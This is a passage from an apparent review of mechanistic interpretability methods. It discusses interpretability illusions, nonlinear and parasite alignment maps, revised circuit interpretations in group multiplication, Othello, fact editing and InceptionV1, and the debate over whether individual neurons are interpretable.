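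Makelov and colleagues' second case is factual recall, where a patch along one direction in an MLP can make a model give the wrong city for a landmark. They show that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit, a simple permanent change to the layer's weights that researchers use to alter the facts a model recalls. These edits might work by opening a dormant route, which may explain an earlier finding that they can succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

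### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions are common but argue that they reflect the network's geometry and are not illusions. The directions along which activations vary need not be perpendicular to those that later layers ignore, so a direction can have a large disconnected part and still be the one the network uses.

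Wu and colleagues illustrate this with neuron 3 of the tiny network. The output depends only on the component of h along (0, 2, 1), so the neuron's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching from 5 into 1 along the connected part gives 1.8 instead of 5. By Makelov and colleagues' test, the neuron that carries x would then count as an illusion.

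This calculation leaves the connected part at its length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but with rescaling the patch gives 5, and neuron 3 passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because its connected part points along (0, 2, 1) too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than neuron 3's result. Either way, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the objection for a different reason.

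The tiny network may have no single correct decomposition. Its output can also be written as x − x + x, where (1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes x, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x and neuron 3 contributes x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the faithful one. They argue that real models are less ambiguous because such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP's neurons and the residual stream.

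Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, so they think the search found nothing. They add that closing the score gap can matter very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the gap closes but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues use the measure because models often spread a signal over several components. Three components that each close half the gap could together change the answer.

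The objection is stronger for factual recall, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. It may therefore represent nothing more general than "give the other answer".

For names, the two teams agree on where the signal is. In their own searches, Wu and colleagues reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, and they traced the signal mainly to the layer's attention heads. Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The remaining dispute is over how to describe a direction that has an effect only when someone patches it. Wu and colleagues are right that it is a real property of the network. But labelling the MLP direction "name position" would also imply that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP for name position,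 and replacing the whole MLP gives good evidence that it doesn't.

### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for variables in flat subspaces. If a network represents a variable along a curve, a rotation may not isolate it, so a researcher might want to allow nonlinear alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly, given five assumptions:

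- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A lookup table can make every swap succeed, whether or not the network uses N. Suppose the table maps each activation to two entries, the value of N and a serial number for the input. If input 52 has a singular subject, its entries are "singular, 52". Swapping in N from a plural sentence gives "plural, 52", which no ordinary input produces. The table can therefore assign that combination any unused activation, including one that makes the network output "are".

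Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested whether training would discover such maps by using small invertible neural networks as alignment maps, first on the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA for the "same or different" variables fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the variables were easier to find. IIA still exceeded 80% on an untrained network.

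They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on IOI, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training.

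The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task. The map is probably solving the task itself. Even an untrained model produces different activations for different sentences, and a flexible map can turn those differences into activations that lead to the right name.

Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's ability improved. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. A linear map can miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but a perfect score with an unrestricted map is uninformative. They call this problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

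### Generalisation and limits on the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping between physical states and computational states is allowed, even very simple objects implement complicated programs. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in this minimal sense, since the map allows someone to control the network, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

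They argue that an explanation should help to predict what happens on untried inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match in the sense used earlier. If the child does this by judging whether the items in each pair are the same and then comparing the two judgements, the child should also be able to do it with arrows after learning to tell "up" from "down". If the child instead relies on a lookup table made for shapes and faces, the table has no entries for arrows.

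Sutter, Minder and colleagues agree that their theorem doesn't guarantee generalisation, and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned maps had low IIA. The perfect scores on untrained models were also on sentences not used in training, but those sentences contained familiar names, which made the test too easy.

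Geiger and colleagues also point out that some of the maps in the theorem are hard to learn. For example, one algorithm for comparing the pairs keeps a copy of the first object. IIA for that algorithm stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps, although the theorem guarantees a perfect map. Training easily found excellent maps for the more natural algorithms.

A second reply is that researchers can restrict the map for principled reasons. Most layers of a neural network begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so information that a linear map can extract is also easy for later layers to use. Geiger and colleagues think this partly justifies linear maps, but they don't treat it as a general rule. They cite small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store which symbol appeared and its length to store when. A linear map would miss this encoding. They knew of no similar case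 in a large pretrained language model, and they expected the right restriction to depend on the system and the task.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the map to linear functions is not enough. In its example, the model with the disconnected gender neuron described at the beginning of this section also has a direction that makes later layers produce "are" instead of "is". A map that joins the neuron and this direction can make the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, a rule that no competent model of English follows. "The man next to the counter" then leads to "is", and "The woman next to the counter" leads to "are".

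In their terms, the gender neuron is a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs into two groups. The other is a *steering direction*, which changes the output. A parasite feature occurs when the alignment map combines two such directions but the network doesn't. Makelov and colleagues' illusion is a special case, in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. In other parasite features, the network may use both directions for unrelated purposes. For example, a real model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she".

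A made-up example in two dimensions shows why linear maps are better at this than rotations. The first coordinate is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and the second is 0 for both. Later layers output "are" if the second coordinate is above 2 and "is" otherwise.

A rotation must read the difference between two inputs along the same direction in which it writes the change. Whatever direction it uses, swapping a feminine source into a masculine base raises the second coordinate by at most 1, so the verb doesn't change. Other linear maps can read along one direction and write along another. One that reads the first coordinate and writes along (1, 3) adds 2·(1, 3) to the masculine base activation (−1, 0), giving (1, 6), which produces "are". With a masculine source and a feminine base, the same map turns (1, 0) into (−1, −6), which produces "is".

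Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and aren't parallel, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together. The last condition ensures that a swap within a group doesn't change the output by accident. They prove a similar theorem for rotations, but it requires the groups to be further apart. In the example, a rotation would be enough if the first coordinate were ±5 instead of ±1.

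The theorem also has a requirement that they don't list. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so a perfect match is possible only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers. A model that outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter" can't match the gender rule perfectly. In the experiment on this rule, when the two subjects had the same gender, the training target was no change. The result therefore concerns how far swaps between genders shift the verb, not whether the model follows the rule.

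### Gender, sentiment and the carried one

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole activation, applied a linear transformation to the first two coordinates, and swapped the first coordinate. For the gender rule, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps for pythia-1b on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 other pairs. Swaps with these maps strongly affected the verb, while swaps with rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

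They repeated the experiment on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation made the intended verb about 8 times as probable relative to the other, and the best flexible map made it about 17 times as probable. In GPT-2 Medium, both made it about 12 times as probable. Rotations may therefore find parasite features too, although the team leaves this open.

A sentiment task gave a similar result on words that were not used to train the map. Llama 3.1 8B had to classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", where the adjectives determine the answer. The team trained a map to make the noun control the sentiment instead, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all new, swapping the type of noun raised the probability of the intended sentiment relative to the other by a factor of about 37.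 Swaps between two nouns of the same type also had an effect, so the map was imperfect.

Nobody would propose these rules as explanations, so parasite features of this kind are harmless. The third task is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down the 1 and carry a one to the tens. An interpretability benchmark included the hypothesis that language models also use a carry variable, but rotations did not reveal one in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of such sums right.

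If the network has a variable for the carried one, giving it the value it has for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the network's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. The more flexible map produced this kind of change with high accuracy at layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded that the map identified this variable.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts. No method of addition involves carrying a 7, but a map could use the same distinction between sums to lower the answer by 7, from 91 to 84. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every amount from 1 to 10. The map's success with 10 is therefore very weak evidence that Llama uses this part of the activation to carry.

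### Plots of the swapped space

The team also plotted the two coordinates that the linear part of each map had transformed. They moved the activations of randomly chosen test inputs to points across this plane and recorded how the output changed. They then marked where the unmodified activations lie.

For the gender rule and the carry, the inputs formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where the output didn't change. The groups were separated along one diagonal, and the regions where the output changed in opposite ways were separated along the other. In the made-up example, feminine subjects lie at (1, 0), but the swap moves a masculine one to (1, 6). Moving it to (1, 0) instead would leave the verb as "is".

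As a control, the team trained the same kind of map on ordinary subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b, where the subject's number determines the verb form. Each input lay in the region that produces the verb form matching its subject, and the direction that separated singular from plural inputs could also steer the output. The flexible map alone therefore does not explain the unusual pattern in the other two plots.

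Finally, they removed the two-dimensional carry subspace from Llama's activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a reported variation of 0.13 points. If Llama's addition depended on this subspace for carrying, accuracy should have fallen much further.

The small drop, together with the plots and the other amounts, makes the carry label hard to defend. The drop doesn't prove that the subspace is unused, since later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing component. Llama may still compute a carry variable somewhere else, or represent it nonlinearly, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out.

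### Which tests catch which failures

The table compares four common tests on the three problems. Some entries are inferences from how each problem arises, because nobody in these studies ran every test on every case.

| Problem | Removing the subspace | New inputs | Untrained network | Allowing only rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map that acts as a lookup table | Little use if the network can't do the task | Catches it if the words are new | Catches it | Largely prevents it |
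| Dormant route | Catches it if the test removes enough | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |
| Parasite feature | Usually catches it | Can miss it | Probably misses it | Makes it less likely |

Testing on new inputs is best at detecting memorisation, as in the lookup table, and much weaker at detecting parasite features. The nonlinear maps failed on new names, and directions fitted to a single pair of facts would probably have failed on new inputs too. But the route through (1, 1, 0)/√2 works for every input, and the sentiment map worked on an entirely new vocabulary.

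An untrained network is a good control for maps that can do the task themselves, but it is less useful against parasite features, which may depend on directions that only training creates. We would not expect an untrained model to contain a direction for verb number, for example, so a map could fail there and still find a parasite in the trained model. A better control is to train the same kind of map on an algorithm that nobody believes the network uses, as with the carried seven. If the false algorithm fits as well as the proposed one, the score is not evidence for either.

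Allowing only rotations prevented the misleading result for the carry, but Makelov and colleagues found the MLP direction with a rotation. The restriction can also hide a variable that the network uses, if the variable's representation is nonlinear.

The result of the necessity test depends on how much the researcher removes. Removing only the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from the tiny network turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to 0. The direction looks essential because removing it has the same effect as patching along it from the input 0. But removing neurons 1 and 2 leaves the output at x. A researcher should therefore remove the whole plane that contains both the discriminative and steering directions, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did for the carry.

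## Published interpretations that later work revised

Researchers have revised several published interpretations that had passed careful tests. In the best-documented case, two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same task but reported different algorithms.

### Multiplying permutations

The task was to combine two permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects. Three cups in a row have six permutations, counting the one that moves nothing. Let ab mean "do b first, then a". Suppose b swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, and a moves every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. The cup from place 1 goes to place 3 and then back to place 1. The cup from place 2 ends in place 3, and the cup from place 3 ends in place 2. So ab swaps the cups in places 2 and 3. The six permutations, with this rule for combining them, form the group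 S₃.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two elements of the same group, for several different groups. Their main example was S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and scores each of the 120 possible answers, c.

They proposed that the network uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying matrices gives the same result as combining permutations. For the cups, the matrix ρ(a) can have a 1 in row i and column j if a moves the cup in place j to place i, and a 0 otherwise. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

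1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c.

With these matrices, the trace counts the cups that end up where they started if you undo c and then do ab. It is 3 when c is the right answer and 1 or 0 for every other candidate. (The S₅ network mainly used smaller matrices that leave out a part common to all permutations, which lowers every trace by one.)

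The evidence covered every stage of the network. Two representations accounted for almost all of the input weights and 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden layer. When they removed the directions that carried the main representation's ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Performance improved when they removed the parts of the output that the algorithm did not predict.

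### The same outputs from cosets

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the set-up for S₅ and S₆ and reached a different conclusion. The paper's explanation starts with subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. In the cups example, the two permutations that don't move the cup in place 3 form a subgroup, because combining them in any order doesn't move it either. The six permutations of S₃ fall into three pairs according to where they send that cup, and each pair is a *coset* of the subgroup.

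A neuron can use cosets to check whether ab moves the cup in place 3 to place 2. Suppose b moves that cup to place p, and a moves the cup in place q to place 2. The answer is yes exactly when p = q. With places 1, 2 and 3 given the values 2, 0 and −2, the neuron subtracts the value of q from the value of p. In the example, p and q are both place 1, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0, which means yes. If b had left the cup in place 3, the result would be −2 − 2 = −4, which means no.

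The ReLU function also turns −4 into 0, so a single neuron gives the same output for some negative answers as for positive ones. A second neuron with the signs reversed distinguishes those cases. Nine such questions, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation of three cups, and 25 are enough for five objects.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a network that only compares cosets will also produce scores that match the traces, and a researcher will be able to recover ρ(ab) from its hidden layer. The answer to "does ab move the cup in place 3 to place 2?" is the entry in row 2, column 3 of ρ(ab), so the nine answers to questions of this form make up the matrix. The trace for a candidate c is the number of cups that ab and c send to the same place, which is also the number of these cosets that ab and c share. The accounts differ only over whether the network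 computes each entry as a sum of products, as in matrix multiplication, or by comparing two places, as the coset neurons do.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account against the matrix account by examining the hidden neurons before the ReLU. If a neuron compares cosets, the part of its input that comes from a should take one value per coset. They searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ and all 1,455 of S₆ for the best match to each neuron. In most neurons, this part of the input hardly varied within a coset, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, which only records whether a permutation is even or odd.

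They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. Because ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, each neuron then carries information that would otherwise take two. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, another result that the matrix account did not predict.

Some of the other interventions are weaker evidence for the coset account than they seem. Reversing the sign of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, and reversing only one reduced it to 0%. The coset account predicts both results, but so does matrix multiplication, since (−ρ(a))(−ρ(b)) = ρ(ab) and a single minus sign gives the right answer the lowest score.

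Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to combine the two accounts in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*. They described the neurons using sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. Within a set, the vectors that can be shuffled into one another correspond to the cosets of a subgroup, so the description contains both earlier ideas. They then used the description to prove guarantees about accuracy, since a correct explanation should make this possible without running the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. For 45% of their S₅ networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time that checking every pair takes. For the other 55%, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too loose. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

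Later work kept Chughtai and colleagues' finding that networks with different random seeds rely on different representations, but rejected their claim that the networks multiply matrices in one step.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

In the Othello case, later work revised the labels. Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They wanted to know whether the model kept track of the board even though it never saw one.

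Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to read from the model's activations whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time. On a randomly initialised model, nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so the probes on the trained model weren't simply working out the board from the move list. Li and colleagues also changed activations until the probe's output for one square was a different disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

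In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description. The model plays both sides, so the next move depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. They relabelled the squares "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and linear probes reached over 99% accuracy in the later layers.

Labels for a disc's owner can look linear even when labels for its colour look nonlinear. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then s × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the activation contains s and t as separate directions, a linear classifier cannot compute their product, just as it cannot compute XOR, and is right on at most three of the four combinations. A probe with a hidden layer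 can compute the product, so the nonlinearity that Li and colleagues detected may have been in the probe.

A linear probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction it finds, so Nanda and colleagues tested the directions by intervening on the model. They flipped a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding or subtracting a multiple of that disc's "mine" direction, without searching for a suitable activation. This changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method. The result also explains why the earlier interventions worked. The player to move is fixed on any given turn, so switching a disc between black and white is the same edit as switching it between "mine" and "theirs".

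The revision kept the main claim, that the model tracks the board and uses it to choose moves, and made it easier to test. "Black" was a natural label, and a sufficiently flexible probe could predict it from the network's activations almost perfectly, but that accuracy gave no sign that a better label existed. The new result doesn't prove that "mine" is the only good label, but it needs a much simpler map from activations to labels, which leaves less room for the map to compute the label itself.

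### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Researchers disagreed about where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, which looks for the activations that carry a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". They first add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives that answer. Then they restore the original activation at one layer and one token, leaving the noise in place, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

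Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a particularly large effect, so Meng and colleagues inferred that these MLPs store the association. Their editing method, ROME, makes a rank-one change to the weights of one such layer, and it could make a model's outputs consistently place the Space Needle in another city. The tracing and editing results seemed to confirm each other.

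Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether editing a fact works best at the layers where tracing gives the strongest signal for it, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They edited many facts at different layers, mainly in the language model GPT-J, and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The two were essentially unrelated. The choice of layer predicted success well, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact barely improved the prediction.

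They considered whether ordinary editing was the wrong comparison, since tracing restores a true answer after noise disrupts it, whereas editing installs a false one. They tried variants of editing that were closer to tracing, including one that made the model give the true answer despite the noise. Even then, tracing only slightly improved predictions of whether an edit would succeed.

An edit can change a model's answer even at a layer that contributed little to the original answer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose the middle layers contribute 4 to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris" and a late layer contributes 1, for a total of 5. If an edit changes the late layer's contribution to −8, the total becomes −4 and the model answers "Paris", although that layer supplied only a fifth of the original preference. The dormant routes that Makelov and colleagues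 described would have a similar effect.

Hase and colleagues showed that tracing results could not be used to infer the best layer for an edit, and ROME's success became much weaker evidence about where facts are stored. Tracing may still correctly identify activations that can restore a fact when noise is added to the subject, and their work did not show otherwise.

Recent work on individual neurons suggests that there may be no short description of where a model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of these methods appeared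 to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A changed answer is therefore poor evidence that an edit has altered the place where the fact was stored.

### The car among the dogs

The fourth case comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers developed in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced a circuit that builds a car detector from neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread into several neurons that mainly detected dogs.

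"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" presented a circuit involving a car neuron as an example of what it called superposition. Dogs and cars rarely fill the same part of an image, so the network could save neurons by storing "car" as a pattern across dog neurons and recovering it later. The circuit was persuasive because it appeared to show the network moving "car" from a neuron of its own into neurons shared with dogs.

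That interpretation requires a later neuron to recover the signal. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and cars, and another responds only to dogs. A later neuron could subtract the second's activation from the first's to recover the car signal. If no later neuron combines them this way, the first neuron still responds to both dogs and cars, but the network isn't using the pair to store information about cars.

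In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretation. He writes that "nothing reads that combination" and that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation. It was the only circuit of this kind in the 2020 article, and he knows of none published since.

高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on Nick Cammarata's essay, describes a new label for the supposed dog neurons. They detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical from left to right, such as the front of a car or a dog looking into the lens. The signal then continues into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs. Cammarata's team reached this account by following gradients through the circuit and ablating connections.

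The original label probably resulted from researchers' heavy reliance in 2020 on feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contain many more dogs than cars, and according to 高, the optimisation tended to get stuck on dog-like images. A picture of a dog's face fits both "dog" and "faces the camera". Telling these labels apart requires images that fit only one of them, such as a dog seen from the side or a symmetrical object that isn't an animal.

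Cammarata has also relabelled neuron 4e:55, the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, it detects V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat activate it too, while round objects push it in the opposite direction. The flames and spray help support this label because nobody would have predicted them from "cats and cars". But the label is very broad, since many objects contain a V somewhere. It would be more convincing with a count of how often V-shaped objects fail to activate the neuron.

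The car neuron still connects to neurons in the next layer, and those neurons still respond to cars. Cammarata has revised the explanation of why the responses occur together, and therefore the example that introduced many researchers to superposition.

### The case for neurons as the natural basis

Cammarata draws a much wider conclusion as a working hypothesis. He thinks a network's own neurons are mostly legible and that researchers turned to learned dictionaries because of bad examples, weak tools and flaws in early architectures.

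This would considerably simplify the question of uniqueness, because the trained weights fix the neurons, leaving no dictionary size, sparsity setting or second random seed to choose. Current language models leave one small ambiguity. A neuron in a typical MLP multiplies two numbers, a gate and a signed value, and adds the result times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Reversing the signs of both the value and the output vector doesn't change what the network computes, so this ambiguity is as harmless as reordering a dictionary. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two can have different meanings, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole".

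His main evidence from vision comes from retraining InceptionV1. The last layer of the original model had almost no interpretable neurons. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger ones had several for particular kinds of car.

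高 describes a more extreme test, in which the team reduced an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Each of the ten neurons had a clear meaning, although superposition might have led one to expect jumbled ones. One neuron combined what had been ten detectors for curves at different angles. This may be a weak test of superposition, because the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues used it only when features were rarely active, and curves are common in images. A layer that had to represent many rare objects would be a stronger test.

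To explain the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound. 高 gives a vision example that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends with broccoli.

This idea needs a strict test, since an inventive enough analyst could connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps. A firmer prediction of the idea is that the intermediate steps should appear in order during training, and Cammarata reports that he has watched neurons grow this way. It would also help to know how often analysts find an equally plausible chain between the top examples of two unrelated neurons.

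The figures for language models are preliminary. Cammarata estimates from audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

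For comparison, he cites the automated labelling project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the criterion all changed between the two results, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure an improvement in networks alone.

### Goodfire's companion study

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

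Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at a time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped its strong activations by role. Most neurons had one role, or one that was far more important than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic even by this standard.

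Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations, token by token, from the description. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.
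- A model wrote new text from the description that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The second test improves on the scores that OpenAI's project used in 2023 because it measures how much a simulation's errors worsen the network's own predictions. Under the 2023 scores, a simulation could correlate well with a neuron's activity and still miss whatever matters to the output.

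### Sparse by share, not by number

The strongest published challenge so far concerns the first finding. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

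Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% also depends on which active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. If its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

Whether this refutes the hypothesis depends on the purpose. It doesn't show that any neuron's label is wrong, and a person could still study neurons one by one. But nobody can read an explanation of a single prediction that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clear its parts are.

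Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. The router may cause some of this selectivity. If it sends an expert mostly chemistry, a neuron there could look like a chemistry neuron, and be labeled as one, without distinguishing chemistry from anything else. inneratom-ai also found that, in two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

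*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to accept part of Cammarata's case without giving up superposition. Linsefors expects networks near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because compressing them everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, neurons could be good units while the residual stream still has no natural axes, and a direction such as "subject number" would still need its own justification.

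### Old tests for the new labels

The new neuron labels have passed some tests that older ones failed, but not all the controls that earlier failures suggest. The 95% accuracy, for example, was measured against random passages, which Huang and colleagues showed rarely contain near misses, such as "2001" for a neuron that responds only to "2000". Accuracy on such a test is also a poor guide to how well a label predicts rare activations. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time either way, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

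The simulation result covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this with evidence that strong activations have most of the effect, a better reason than earlier studies had for reading only the top examples. Still, a neuron's weak activations, which the descriptions capture least precisely, can matter on particular inputs. Text that activates a neuron very strongly shows that the description captures something sufficient to activate it, but not what else would.

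Comparison with random directions undermined the early labels for BERT neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the descriptions need the same comparison. If agents with the same tools could describe random combinations of neurons equally well, the 95% figure would reflect the agents' abilities rather than a property of the neurons. An untrained network would also be a useful control, because Heap and colleagues' labels scored well on one.

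testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which texts the results rest on. An interpretation is most valuable when a model does something new, so the post asks for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It suggests a simple standard, which is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

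Labels also have to describe a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatically generated label describes when it is active and doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, although its output has the same effect in both contexts. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

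That figure can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 2–4%, because it counts contributions to the output on sampled inputs, while Cammarata's counts poles that nobody understands. A neuron with a single output isn't necessarily a good monitor. The "John" neuron would be a poor detector of password cracking, because it would also respond to the Bible. In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods did.

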